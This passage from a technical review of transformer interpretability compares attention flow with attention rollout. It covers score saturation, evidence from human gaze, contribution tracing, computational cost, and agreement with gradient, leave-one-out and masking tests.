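How close the scores come to this bound depends on the depth of the network and on how widely attention spreads. Suppose a transformer has ten tokens and perfectly even attention, so that every raw weight is 0.1. After residual adjustment, each position has a weight of 0.55 on itself and 0.05 on each of the others. The scores for a position in the top layer are:

| Number of layers | Flow to another token | Flow to its own token | Rollout, another token | Rollout, own token |
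|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.075 | 0.325 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.0875 | 0.2125 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.094 | 0.156 |

With two layers, ten separate routes lead to another token, one through each middle position, and each can carry a flow of 0.05. By the fourth layer, the flow reaches its limit of 1. The middle of the network rarely restricts the flow, because the edges between two adjacent layers have a total capacity of 10, while at most 1 can leave the source. Rollout's score for another token stays below 0.1 at every depth.

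The tie can persist even when attention is uneven. Suppose that in the top layer of the four-layer network, the source puts raw attention of 0.55 on the position of token 5 and 0.05 on each of the other positions, including its own. The three lower layers stay the same. Token 5's position now gets eleven times as much raw attention as any other, yet the maximum flow to every token is still 1. The extra capacity towards token 5 doesn't increase its flow, which was already at the limit, and flow to the other tokens can be rerouted through the lower layers. Rollout does reflect the change, giving token 5 a score of 0.122, the source's own token 0.153, and each of the others 0.091.

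The running example saturates in the same way. Adding copies of its layer 1 below the output layer gives these scores:

| Number of layers | Flow to tokens 1, 2, 3 | Rollout for tokens 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8, 0.5, 0.6 | 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 | 0.30, 0.34, 0.36 |
| 4 | 0.8, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.25, 0.38, 0.37 |

The layer-1 capacities into the three tokens sum to 0.8, 1.1 and 1.1. With four layers, each token's score equals the bound set by its sum, so tokens 2 and 3 tie. Token 1 has the highest score with two layers and the lowest with four, although the output position's own attention is the same in both cases. In a deep network with widely spread attention, a token's score can therefore depend only on how much attention it receives in the first layer.

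The bound can also be far above the actual flow. If attention is sharp in the higher layers, a bottleneck may form there. For example, if every position in layers 2 and 3 of the four-layer, ten-token network attends only to itself, those layers move nothing between positions, and the network behaves as if it had two layers. The flow to another token drops from 1 to 0.5, while the bound remains 1. The causal mask in a decoder also creates bottlenecks. In the evenly attending three-token decoder described earlier, token 2 had a score of 0.83 in deep networks, although its layer-1 capacities sum to 0.92, because some of the source's capacity leads to position 1, from which no route leads to token 2.

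Saturation therefore doesn't occur in every transformer, but it is a risk. One can check for it by summing each column of A1, capping the sums at 1, and comparing the results with the flow scores. Where they match, the higher layers have not affected the scores.

This bound follows directly from a textbook theorem, but no paper on attention flow appears to state it. The closest published observation is from Metzger and colleagues, who base their decoder correction on the fact that flow depends on the number of edges even when all capacities are equal. They also warn that absolute flow values have no meaning across architectures and that users should compare only tokens in the same layer of the same model. Saturation is another reason for this advice, since adding layers can raise a score from 0.05 to 1 without changing how evenly the model attends.

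Rollout also has a problem with depth, because its rows can become more alike as layers are added. *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (2025) plotted rollout for two texts in six language models, including BERT, RoBERTa and Llama-3.2-3B. The scores were concentrated on a few unimportant tokens and were similar for both texts. Neither method reliably keeps information from the upper layers, but rollout usually preserves small differences between scores where attention flow can produce exact ties.

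### Evidence from human gaze

An eye-tracking study offers some evidence on how much depth matters in trained models. In *Do Transformer Models Show Similar Attention Patterns to Task-Specific Human Gaze?*, Brandl, Eberle and colleagues (2022) compared attention flow with the time that twelve native English speakers spent looking at each word. The readers judged the sentiment of 400 sentences from film reviews and looked for relations between entities in 407 sentences from Wikipedia. For each model, Brandl and colleagues computed flows to the input from an early, a middle and the final layer, and correlated them with reading times.

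| Model | Sentiment: first, middle, last layer | Relations: first, middle, last layer |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.62, 0.61, 0.62 | 0.55, 0.53, 0.56 |
| BERT-large | 0.61, 0.63, 0.63 | 0.54, 0.55, 0.55 |
| RoBERTa | 0.54, 0.42, 0.51 | 0.43, 0.33, 0.41 |
| T5 | 0.53, 0.50, 0.51 | 0.44, 0.40, 0.42 |

The starting layer made little difference, except for a dip in RoBERTa's middle layer. Brandl and colleagues attributed this to attention flow limiting each path to its lowest-capacity edge. The minimum-cut bound suggests a more specific explanation. If the limiting edges are mostly in layer 1, starting from a higher layer changes little.

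The numbers also weaken their argument that attention flow matters because it takes account of the layered structure. They based this on raw attention from BERT's last layer, which had a correlation of only 0.14 on the sentiment task. But a flow from the first layer did as well as a flow through all twelve layers, even though it passes through a single edge and so needs no maximum-flow computation. The gain may come from using the first layer's weights instead of the last layer's.

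Similar correlations do not prove that the scores are similar, because two rankings that each correlate at 0.62 with reading times could correlate with each other anywhere from −0.23 to 1. Both could also reflect something simpler, such as word frequency. A baseline based only on how rare each word is in general English reached 0.66 on the sentiment task, higher than any of the models. Within single word classes, attention flow's correlation on that task was much lower, at 0.16 for both nouns and verbs and 0.12 for proper nouns. Much of the overall correlation therefore probably comes from differences between kinds of words, such as short function words and longer content words.

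Brandl and colleagues also used entropy to measure how evenly each method spreads its scores. A perfectly even spread would give the maximum entropy, 4.09 bits.

| Scores | Entropy, sentiment task | Entropy, relation task |
|---|---|---|
| Human reading times | 3.44 | 3.38 |
| Attention flow, BERT | 3.57 | 3.54 |
| Attention flow, RoBERTa | 3.61 | 3.60 |
| Attention flow, T5 | 3.61 | 3.63 |
| Raw attention in last layer, BERT | 2.37 | 2.48 |

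An entropy of 3.57 bits is equivalent to an even split among about 12 tokens, and the maximum of 4.09 bits is equivalent to an even split among about 17. Attention flow therefore spreads its scores widely, much more so than last-layer raw attention, which fits Abnar and Zuidema's remark about sets of tokens. Human reading times were almost as even, so a wide spread is not a fault in itself.

The measured entropies are too low for all the residual-adjusted scores to have been saturated. If every score lay between 0.5 and 1, the entropy could not be more than about 0.09 bits below the maximum, which would be about 4.0, but the measured values were clearly lower. Either bottlenecks in the higher layers kept some scores down, or the networks had no residual term, in which case saturated scores could fall well below 0.5. The gaze study is therefore compatible with a strong influence of the first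 layer but doesn't show that the scores reached the bound.

Task training had almost no effect on the match with human gaze. Fine-tuning BERT for sentiment left its three correlations at 0.62, 0.61 and 0.62. On 48 sentences that people had read both normally and while looking for relations, BERT's flow matched gaze from normal reading better than gaze from the relation search (0.69 against 0.62). Gaze is evidence about how people read, not about which words the model used. Brandl and colleagues examined the model's use of words in a separate input-reduction test.

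### What the capacities omit

Even without saturation, an attention weight is only part of what determines a token's effect. For one attention head, the update to position i is

Σⱼ αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ),

where αᵢⱼ is the attention weight on position j, xⱼ is the vector at that position and f is a learned transformation. The transformed vector f(xⱼ) is usually called the value vector, and its length matters as much as the weight. A weight of 0.6 on a value vector of length 1 adds a vector of length 0.6. A weight of 0.2 on a value vector of length 5 adds one of length 1. Attention flow would give the first edge three times the capacity of the second, although it contributes less.

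The attention graph also has no edges for the feed-forward networks, which can amplify, erase or transform what a position has received. Metzger and colleagues name this omission as a main limitation. In *Information Flow Routes*, a method for tracing contributions through language models, Ferrando and Voita (2024) found that feed-forward blocks generally had higher importance than single attention heads. This comparison somewhat favours feed-forward blocks, because the method divides attention into heads but treats each feed-forward block as a whole.

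Capacities also don't show whether a token pushes the model towards its prediction or away from it, because the attention weight is positive in both cases. Opposing contributions are common. Mark Oskin, in *Through the Looking Glass*, split each prediction of 18 models into contributions from feed-forward units and attention channels. The contributions against the predicted token added up to a median of seven times the net total in its favour.

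Finally, attention flow gives the same scores whichever class the user asks about. A sentiment classifier computes its attention weights once, so the flow scores for "positive" and "negative" are identical. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht's gradient-based variants do depend on the chosen output, but they discard negative values.

An example from Metzger and colleagues shows how much this can matter. They gave a RoBERTa sentiment classifier three versions of a sentence:

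| Sentence | Probability of "negative" | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| John is a killer. | 0.95 | 0.003 |
| John is a good killer. | 0.89 | 0.008 |
| John is a good killer, followed by a smiling emoji | 0.10 | 0.59 |

The emoji reversed the prediction, but in all three versions "killer" had the highest flow of any ordinary token and the emoji's flow was low. The flow for some individual heads reached 1.0 at the emoji, so averaging the heads hid a connection that probably mattered. A user who looked only at the averaged scores would have concluded that "killer" caused the positive prediction.

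### Tracing measured contributions

One way to address these omissions is to measure what each part of the model adds and trace that instead. Oskin considered using maximum flow to do this in an appendix but rejected it for two reasons. First, capacities can't be negative, and replacing negative contributions with their absolute values or with zero would distort the result. Second, maximum flow scores a path by its lowest-capacity edge, which measures how much could pass along the path rather than how much does.

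Oskin proposed adding up contributions over paths. If one path from a token adds 3.0 to the score of an answer and another subtracts 2.9, the net effect is 0.1. Shared edges cause no problem, because signed contributions add up provided the model behaves linearly around the current input. The arithmetic is the same as in rollout, with signed contributions in place of attention weights. The sum doesn't predict the effect of removing a component, because the remaining components then compute something different.

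The objection about signs applies to Oskin's contributions but not directly to attention weights, which are never negative. The objection about narrow edges applies to both. Oskin describes ranking components by their total influence over all paths as a next step, so the appendix contains an argument for path sums but no test of them against attention flow.

Ferrando and Voita had already built a practical method for tracing contributions. It works as follows:

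1. Start from the vector in the top layer that produces the prediction.
2. Write this vector as a sum of the vectors that feed into it: the weighted value vectors from attention, the residual connection and the feed-forward output.
3. Score each part by how much of the sum it accounts for.
4. Keep the parts whose score exceeds a threshold, and repeat the process for the positions they came from.

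For a part z of a sum y, the unscaled score is

max(‖y‖₁ − ‖z − y‖₁, 0),

where ‖y‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of y's components. Dividing by the total over all parts turns the scores into shares. Suppose three parts, (3, 1), (2, −1) and (−1, 1), add up to (4, 1). Their unscaled scores are 4, 1 and 0, so their shares are 0.8, 0.2 and 0.

This corrects for value vectors and includes feed-forward blocks, but it still loses signs. The third part pulls the first component the wrong way and gets a score of zero, the same as a part that does nothing. The method also measures contributions to a vector, not to a particular answer. Ferrando and Voita applied it to GPT-2 on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They found most of the heads that earlier research had linked to predicting "Mary", but also heads that were active regardless of the task.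 They removed these general-purpose heads by comparing the results with those for sentences containing three different names.

*Harmonic Circuit* (Yu and Xia, 2026) applied this method to two models that write music as text, ChatMusician-7B and MuPT-190M. The models had to predict the root of the final chord in 963 folk-tune excerpts that should end on the home chord. Yu and Xia traced contributions back from the prediction and selected fewer than 6% of the edges between different positions. Setting the attention weights on these edges to zero removed most of the models' ability to predict the right root, while doing the same to an equal number of random edges changed almost nothing.

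This is direct evidence that the selected edges matter, which attention flow scores alone cannot provide. But random edges are an easy comparison, because most edges in a transformer have very little weight. A comparison with removing the edges with the highest attention weights would have been a better test of whether measuring contributions adds information beyond the attention weights.

Other tools change only part of the calculation. *InTraVisTo* (Brunello, Rigamonti and colleagues, 2025) is a visualisation tool that traces proportions backwards, much as rollout does, but with measured shares for each block. An attention block's share is the length of its update divided by the sum of the lengths of the update and the vector carried by the residual connection. If these lengths are 2 and 8, attention gets 20%, whereas the residual adjustment would always give it 50%. The tool calculates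 shares for feed-forward blocks in the same way. It still splits attention's share among tokens in proportion to averaged attention weights, so it does not use individual tokens' value vectors in that step.

*Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (Guo, Lin et al., 2026) traces contributions to a chosen answer token in models that answer questions from retrieved documents. It uses circuit tracing, which replaces the feed-forward blocks with more interpretable substitutes and holds the attention weights fixed. This makes the computation linear, so contributions can be added up along paths, as Oskin suggests. In Llama-3 8B, the graphs for correct answers had longer paths and spread influence over more nodes than the graphs for wrong answers.

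Based on these findings, Guo and colleagues strengthened attention between question tokens in the lower layers, weakened early attention to the retrieved text, and strengthened the links between the question and the answer in the higher layers. Accuracy on 667 questions with misleading passages rose from 56.5% to 61.6%. This suggests that traced contributions can point to useful changes, but it doesn't confirm every detail of the graphs. Because the method holds attention fixed, it also can't explain why the model attended where it did.

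### The case for a simple diagnostic

Abnar and Zuidema offered attention flow as a diagnostic tool for visualisation and debugging, not as a full account of a prediction. They deliberately kept to ideas that need only attention weights, and warned users to interpret the scores with caution because the method makes many simplifying assumptions. The criticism that it ignores value vectors or signs therefore applies more to how people have used the method than to what Abnar and Zuidema claimed for it.

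This defence has limits. Needing only attention weights helps when someone has saved them but no longer has the model, or when an unusual architecture makes contributions hard to separate. But anyone who can run the model can usually measure contributions too. Ferrando and Voita's method runs the model once per text. It processed a batch of 50 examples in 5 seconds, compared with 8 minutes for an established method that repeatedly alters the model's internal values.

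A debugging tool also needs to point users to the tokens that affect the prediction. A false lead does little harm, because the user can replace the high-scoring word and see whether the prediction changes. Missing an important token is worse, because the user may never test it. In the "killer" example, the emoji was the one token that reversed the prediction, but the low flow to it would have given a user no reason to try replacing it.

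## How much does attention flow cost compared with rollout?

Attention flow takes much longer to compute than rollout, and the gap grows with the length of the text. On short texts, researchers have measured attention flow taking one to two seconds and rollout taking less than a fifth of a second. Rollout only multiplies and adds attention weights, while attention flow solves a maximum-flow problem, usually once for every input token.

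### The size of the graph

With n tokens and d layers, the attention graph of an encoder has n(d + 1) nodes and dn² edges. For 128 tokens and 12 layers, that makes 1,664 nodes and 196,608 edges. Doubling the length of the text doubles the nodes and quadruples the edges. In a decoder, the causal mask removes almost half of the edges, which leaves 99,072 in this example.

### The published bounds

Abnar and Zuidema give a time complexity of O(dn²) for rollout and O(d²n⁴) for attention flow, but derive neither. O(dn²) means that the number of steps grows at most in proportion to dn².

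The rollout bound is correct for a single output position. Its scores form one row of the rollout matrix, and computing that row takes n² multiplications for each layer below the top one, or 180,224 in the example. But Abnar and Zuidema define rollout as a product of whole matrices, which gives the scores for all n positions at once. Each matrix product takes n³ multiplications by the ordinary method, so computing the full rollout matrix takes O(dn³), or about 23 million in the example, which is still little work for a modern computer.

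The flow bound equals the square of the number of edges. It also equals the total time for n runs of an algorithm whose running time is proportional to nodes times edges, since n × dn × dn² = d²n⁴. Dadush, Orlin and colleagues (2025) explain in *From Incremental Transitive Cover to Strongly Polynomial Maximum Flow* that such algorithms exist. The bound therefore holds for scoring all tokens against one output position, but is too high by a factor of n for a single token.

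Abnar and Zuidema suggest using any maximum-flow algorithm, but the textbook algorithms don't all meet their bound. Edmonds–Karp is a version of the Ford–Fulkerson method that always picks a shortest augmenting path. Dinic's algorithm fills many shortest paths in each round. Push–relabel moves flow from node to node and sends back whatever cannot reach the sink. The table gives each algorithm's worst-case step count for one flow, ignoring constant factors, where V is the number of nodes and E is the number of edges.

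| Algorithm | General bound | On the attention graph | 128 tokens, 12 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edmonds–Karp | VE² | d³n⁵ | 64 trillion |
| Dinic | V²E | d³n⁴ | 540 billion |
| Push–relabel (first-in, first-out version) | V³ | d³n³ | 4.6 billion |
| Best bound that doesn't depend on the capacities | VE | d²n³ | 330 million |

For comparison, d²n⁴ is 39 billion. The bounds for Edmonds–Karp and Dinic exceed this for a single token, and the push–relabel bound exceeds it when all 128 tokens need a score. These bounds are worst cases over all possible networks, and attention graphs may be much easier, so the counts are a poor guide to actual running time.

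### Newer maximum-flow algorithms

Chen, Kyng and colleagues published the first almost-linear algorithm for maximum flow in 2022. According to Dadush and colleagues, the best version takes E^(1+o(1)) log U steps, where U is the largest capacity after scaling to whole numbers. The o(1) term shrinks towards zero as the network grows, so the time is almost proportional to the number of edges. At that speed, scoring all tokens for one output position would take roughly dn³ steps, about the same as the full rollout table.

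These algorithms are still too complicated to help in practice. Bernstein, Blikstad and colleagues (2025), in *Combinatorial Maximum Flow via Weighted Push-Relabel on Shortcut Graphs*, present a simpler algorithm that takes O(V² log¹⁹V log U) steps. They also wrote a complete C++ version, to their knowledge the first for any algorithm provably faster than E√V. They knew of only a partial implementation of the 2022 algorithm. They call their version "not at all practical", mainly because of the log¹⁹V factor, which exceeds 10¹⁶ for a network of 1,664 nodes.

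Results from 2026 have simplified the theory of maximum flow but have not made the algorithms much faster. *Maximum Flow Without the Outer IPM* (Li and Wice, 2026) reaches the almost-linear bound without the interior-point method that earlier algorithms used as their outer loop. An interior-point method approaches the best solution in many small steps while staying within the constraints. *Directed Global Minimum Cut in Almost-Linear Time* (2026) still relies on an almost-linear maximum-flow algorithm from 2023. The exponent can hardly go lower, because an exact algorithm generally has to read every edge.

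*Combinatorial Minimum Cost Flow in Almost-Linear Time on Dense Graphs* (2026) cites a simple algorithm from 2024 that finds approximate maximum flows in directed graphs without cycles. This algorithm may suit attention flow, because every edge in the attention graph leads to the next layer, so the graph has no cycles. An approximate flow would probably be good enough, since attention weights represent the model only roughly.

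### One run per token or one run in all

Separate flow takes 128 runs to explain the CLS position of a 128-token text, one per token. It takes 16,384 runs to fill the full table that rollout produces, which has every top-layer position against every token. If the algorithm takes VE steps, doubling the text length means eight times as much work per run and twice as many runs, so explaining one position takes 16 times as much work. Computing one rollout row takes only four times as much.

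Joint flow needs a single run regardless of the number of tokens, but it gives different scores.

In a two-layer network, we can compute attention flow with the sum of minima from the running example instead of running a maximum-flow algorithm. Scoring all n tokens for one position this way takes about n² comparisons and additions, roughly the same work as rollout.

### Measured running times

Azarkhalili and Libbrecht timed several methods on the sentence "although this dog is not cute, it is very smart." Rollout took 0.154 seconds and attention flow took 2.301 seconds, about 15 times as long. KernelSHAP and integrated gradients, two established methods that run the model many times, took about as long as attention flow, at 2.342 and 2.701 seconds respectively.

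The factor of 15 probably understates the difference between the two calculations. Raw attention took 0.123 seconds, presumably for running the model and extracting the weights. Subtracting this leaves 0.031 seconds for rollout and 2.178 seconds for attention flow, which is about 70 times as long. The attention flow timing also covers only a single joint flow on a small graph. The sentence has about 14 tokens, counting punctuation and the two tokens that BERT adds, which gives roughly 2,400 edges in a 12-layer model. The 128-token graph has more than 80 times as many edges.

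Metzger and colleagues timed separate flow computations for their GPT-2 prompt about John's profession. Computing the flow values took 1.38 seconds after the first predicted token, 1.50 after the fourth and 2.09 after the sixth. Metzger and colleagues used NetworkX, a graph library written in Python, on a personal machine, while Azarkhalili and Libbrecht used CVXPY, a general-purpose optimisation package. Specialised compiled code would probably be much faster than either, so the measured times depend heavily on the software.

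In *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022), rollout took an average of 0.0004 seconds per text on SST-2, a collection of film-review sentences labelled by sentiment. The model's prediction took 0.024 seconds, so rollout added less than 2% to the running time. The paper doesn't report a time for attention flow.

Their prediction time also allows a rough comparison with blank-out. A 14-token sentence needs 15 predictions, one for the original and one for each replacement. At 0.024 seconds each, they take 0.36 seconds, compared with the 2.3 seconds Azarkhalili and Libbrecht measured for attention flow. The models and machines differed, but with the software used so far, attention flow can take longer than directly testing the effect of replacing each token.

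### Why graphics processors help little

Transformers normally run on graphics processors (GPUs), which perform thousands of similar operations at once. This suits rollout, because a GPU can calculate all the entries of a matrix product independently. An augmenting-path algorithm runs largely in sequence, because each search depends on the capacity left by earlier paths. The searches also access memory irregularly and vary in length, which makes it hard to use all of a GPU at once.

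Maximum flow can be computed in parallel, although Azarkhalili and Libbrecht list as a limitation that optimisation problems generally cannot be. Parallel versions of push–relabel exist, as Bernstein and colleagues mention. Flows to different tokens also don't depend on each other, so a computer with 12 processor cores can work on 12 tokens at a time. This shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total work.

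Attention flow also needs more memory. Rollout can multiply each layer's weights into a running product and then discard them, whereas a maximum-flow algorithm needs the weights of all layers at once. For 10,000 tokens and 12 layers, the 1.2 billion averaged weights take up 4.8 gigabytes at four bytes each, before counting the memory needed to record the flow.

### Missing benchmark results

The computation required has left gaps in the evidence on attention flow. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020) compared explanation methods on image classifiers and a text benchmark. It included rollout but left out attention flow "for computational reasons", describing it as much slower. The image tests used the 50,000 pictures in ImageNet's validation set. A common type of image transformer divides each picture into 196 patches, so computing a separate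 flow between the CLS token and each patch would take almost ten million runs for the whole set.

Ali and colleagues tested other methods on nine datasets but attention flow on only two, SST-2 and BACE (a collection of 1,522 molecules). They said this was because attention flow required a great deal of computation. In an additional test on SST-2, they ran it on only 30% of the data.

At least one of these omissions may have been unnecessary. Their models for BACE and for MNIST, a set of 70,000 images of handwritten digits, each had two layers. If they wanted separate flows, the sum of minima would have given exact scores for MNIST with about as much computation as rollout. The amount of computation alone doesn't explain why they skipped a set of 5,052 tweets labelled by emotion, since SST-2 was larger, with 11,844 texts.

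The larger gap in testing is on longer texts. Ali and colleagues left attention flow out of their tests on IMDB, a set of full film reviews. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht did use IMDB, but they ran only joint flow, on a sample of 5,000 reviews to limit the computation.

### Shrinking the graph

Metzger and colleagues suggest several shortcuts for large models. The simplest is to build the network once and change only the source or sink for each token, which doesn't affect the scores. The others skip some inner layers, merge layers by averaging their attention weights, or group several tokens into one node. These shrink the network, so the scores are approximate.

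Merging the layers of a 12-layer model in pairs halves the number of edges and reduces the product of nodes and edges to about a quarter. Metzger and colleagues again assume that heads keep the same tasks across layers. But merging successive layers can change the scores even if their weights are identical.

The three-layer version of the running example shows this. Its two lower layers are identical, so merging them by averaging is the same as removing one. The scores of tokens 1, 2 and 3 change from 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 to 0.8, 0.5 and 0.6, and token 1 moves from last place to first. Skipping the middle layer has the same effect. The removed layer had provided additional routes to tokens 2 and 3, which the average does not preserve.

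Grouping tokens reduces the number of edges and maximum-flow runs. If 128 tokens make up 100 words, using one node per word reduces the edges in a 12-layer network from 196,608 to 120,000 and the runs from 128 to 100. Each group gets a single score, which cannot be divided among its tokens afterwards. Grouping can also change other tokens' scores. If the merged node keeps the total capacity of the original edges, flow that arrives at one token's position can leave from another's, so the maximum flow either stays the same or rises.

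Metzger and colleagues give the example of joining "predict" and "ed", which loses little because few users need a separate score for a word ending. Joining "not" and "good" would save as much time, but the result would no longer show which word had the higher flow.

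## Does attention flow agree with gradients, ablation and masking tests?

Attention flow agrees well with blank-out and gradients in the small grammar model that Abnar and Zuidema trained, but it barely agrees with gradients in a sentiment classifier. In masking tests, which remove or restore tokens in order of their scores, it does better than a random order but worse than the best gradient-based methods. It does better than rollout in some tests but not in others.

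### The subject-verb experiment

Abnar and Zuidema ran their main test on 2,000 sentences in which the model had to predict whether a missing verb was singular or plural. They chose this task because it is clear which word should matter. For each sentence, they ranked the tokens by their scores for the CLS position and compared that ranking with the rankings from blank-out and input gradients. The table gives the average rank correlations for CLS in each of the six layers.

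| Reference and score | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank-out: raw attention | 0.69 | 0.10 | −0.11 | −0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Blank-out: rollout | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Blank-out: attention flow | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Gradients: raw attention | 0.53 | 0.16 | −0.06 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.46 |
| Gradients: rollout | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
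| Gradients: attention flow | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.61 |

Layer 6 matters most because the classifier uses the CLS vector from that layer. Attention flow and rollout both clearly beat raw attention there. The two methods score about the same on blank-out, and attention flow is 0.07 ahead on gradients. Its largest lead over rollout on blank-out is in layer 3 (0.70 against 0.51), but a user who wants to explain the model's answer has little reason to start there.

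The results vary a lot between sentences. In layer 6, the spread around the average correlation with blank-out is 0.39 for raw attention, 0.24 for rollout and 0.22 for attention flow. For correlation with gradients, the spreads are 0.35, 0.31 and 0.28. If these are standard deviations and the correlations follow a bell curve, raw attention's correlation with blank-out is below zero in almost a quarter of sentences, though usually only slightly. With 2,000 sentences, the averages are precise to within about 0.01, so the lead of 0.07 on gradients is probably real, but the difference of 0.01 on blank-out is too small to be meaningful.

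Abnar and Zuidema concluded that attention flow is more reliable than rollout. The table supports this for the middle layers and for gradients, but not for blank-out in the layer the classifier uses.

### Why the first layer does so well

Raw attention in layer 1 has a correlation of 0.69 with blank-out, about the same as attention flow and rollout after six layers. Its correlation with gradients is 0.53, close to rollout's 0.54 and somewhat below attention flow's 0.61. Raw attention from a single layer therefore gives most of the agreement. The comparison with raw attention in layer 6 overstates the gain from tracing attention through the layers.

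Yet in layer 1, the average correlation is only 0.32 for rollout and attention flow, compared with 0.69 for raw attention. The residual adjustment must cause this drop, since both methods return the adjusted weights in layer 1. For CLS, the adjustment halves every weight and then adds 0.5 to the weight on CLS itself, so the only change to the ranking is that CLS moves to first place.

In a short sentence, a single token can change the correlation this much. Suppose a score ranks ten tokens exactly as blank-out does, with CLS last. Moving CLS to first place in the score's ranking pushes the other nine tokens down by one, and the correlation falls from 1 to 0.45.

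The correlations may therefore rise from layer 1 to layer 6 because the residual connection gives CLS less of an advantage as the number of layers grows, so CLS can drop back down the ranking. In the running example, token 1, the output position's own token, ranks first with two layers but last with three, under both rollout and attention flow. Some of the apparent benefit of tracing through more layers could thus come from correcting a problem that the residual adjustment created. Recomputing the correlations without CLS would settle this, but the published tables don't include that comparison.

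Attention flow's correlation with blank-out also stops improving early, staying at 0.70 or 0.71 from layer 3 upwards. This is the expected result if the first layer limits most of the flow, as it does in a saturated network.

### The sentiment test

Abnar and Zuidema repeated the gradient comparison on 100 sentences from SST-2, the film-review collection. They used DistilBERT, a smaller, six-layer version of BERT, fine-tuned to classify sentiment.

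| Score | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Rollout | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Attention flow | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.14 |

None of the three methods reaches an average correlation of 0.15. Abnar and Zuidema acknowledged that the correlations were very low but described rollout and attention flow as slightly better than raw attention. With a spread of about 0.2 and only 100 sentences, each average is uncertain by about 0.02, so differences this small could be due to chance.

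The drop from 0.61 to 0.14 has several possible causes, because the model, its training and the task all changed at once. One is that verb number depends mainly on one noun, whereas several words can carry the sentiment of a review. Another is that gradients are a poor guide to what DistilBERT uses, in which case the low correlation doesn't reflect a flaw in attention flow. A blank-out comparison on the same sentences would have helped separate these explanations, but the paper doesn't report one for DistilBERT.

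### What a high correlation shows

A correlation between two importance scores measures only how similarly they rank the tokens. Michael Neely and colleagues compared attention-based explanations with several established methods in *Order in the Court* (2021) and *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022). They found that, in most cases, the established methods did not agree with one another either. They concluded that rank correlation does not measure the quality of an explanation and that researchers should stop using it to judge attention.

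Their argument applies to high correlations as well as low ones. If two established methods rank the tokens differently, attention flow cannot agree closely with both, so a low correlation with one of them doesn't show that attention flow is wrong. A high correlation may mean only that both scores share a bias, such as a preference for content words over function words. The DistilBERT result and the 0.61 in the grammar model are therefore both weak evidence, the first against attention flow and the second for it.

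The coefficient also weights every place in the ranking equally, so swapping the first two of ten tokens lowers it as much as swapping the last two, although a user cares far more about the top of the list. Suppose blank-out gives first place to "key", the word that decides the answer, and another score ranks it fifth but keeps the other nine tokens in the same order. The correlation is still 0.88. An average of 0.70 therefore doesn't show whether a score finds the decisive word in most sentences or often misses it.

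Neely's objection applies less to blank-out than to gradients, because blank-out changes the input and measures the model's response instead of estimating it. This kind of test is called leave-one-out. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) treats it as the target that a method that needs less computation should approximate. The case for this is that leave-one-out answers a clear question, how much the prediction would change without a given token, so a method that disagrees with it is wrong about that question.

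Leave-one-out tests one token at a time, so it can give low scores to two words that duplicate each other. An attention-based score that ranked both words at the top would be right about the pair, but would correlate less with leave-one-out. The result also depends on whether the test substitutes an unknown-word token, substitutes a mask token or deletes the word, since the model can respond differently to each.

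If leave-one-out gives the right answer, as using it for a benchmark assumes, users can run it instead of attention flow, and on a short sentence it may be faster. Agreement between the two therefore makes attention flow useful mainly when someone has the attention weights but can't run the model again.

### Restoring and removing tokens

Masking tests address the problem with changing single tokens by changing several at once. They compare methods by how the model's output changes, so they don't need a second importance score as a reference. However, text full of mask or unknown-word tokens is unlike ordinary writing, so the model's response to it may reveal little about how it processes normal sentences. This problem affects every method in a test, so a comparison between methods is more informative than the size of any one result.

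Ali and colleagues ran two such tests on attention flow:

- **Activation:** Start with a text in which UNK has replaced every token. Restore the original tokens one by one, from the highest score to the lowest, and record the probability of the correct class. The result is the area under this curve. A good ranking restores the important words early and gives a large area.
- **Pruning:** Start with the full text and replace tokens with UNK, beginning with those whose scores are closest to zero. Record the squared change in the model's output before its conversion to probabilities. A good ranking changes the output little at first and gives a small area.

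For BACE, the molecule dataset, the tests add and remove graph nodes instead of words. The table compares attention flow with a random order, last-layer attention and gradient-based methods. Ali and colleagues proposed a form of relevance propagation, which starts from the model's output for one class and passes it back through the layers, dividing it among the inputs at each step. They treat the attention weights and the scaling factor of the normalisation step as constants during this backward pass, because otherwise the total is not preserved.

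| Method | Activation, SST-2 | Activation, BACE | Pruning, SST-2 | Pruning, BACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.664 | 0.624 | 3.97 | 1.95 |
| Attention in the last layer | 0.712 | 0.620 | 2.56 | 1.99 |
| Attention flow | 0.711 | 0.637 | 2.52 | 1.87 |
| Attention rollout | 0.713 | 0.653 | 2.43 | 1.77 |
| Attention combined with gradients | 0.821 | 0.675 | 2.26 | 1.66 |
| Gradient times input | 0.847 | 0.646 | 2.10 | 2.06 |
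| Relevance propagation | 0.908 | 0.707 | 1.56 | 1.61 |

On the SST-2 activation test, last-layer attention, attention flow and rollout score almost the same. Tracing attention through the layers didn't help here, unlike in the subject-verb experiment, where last-layer attention was far behind. Attention flow's score is only 19% of the way from that of a random order to that of relevance propagation. On BACE, attention flow gets 16% of the way and rollout 35%.

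Attention flow does better on the SST-2 pruning test, where it covers 60% of the distance. The activation test depends mostly on the highest-ranked words and the pruning test on the lowest-ranked, so attention flow seems to be better at identifying words the model can do without than at finding the few that decide the sentiment. This fits its tendency to give similar scores to a whole set of tokens. But last-layer attention does almost as well on the pruning test, so this strength isn't unique to attention flow.

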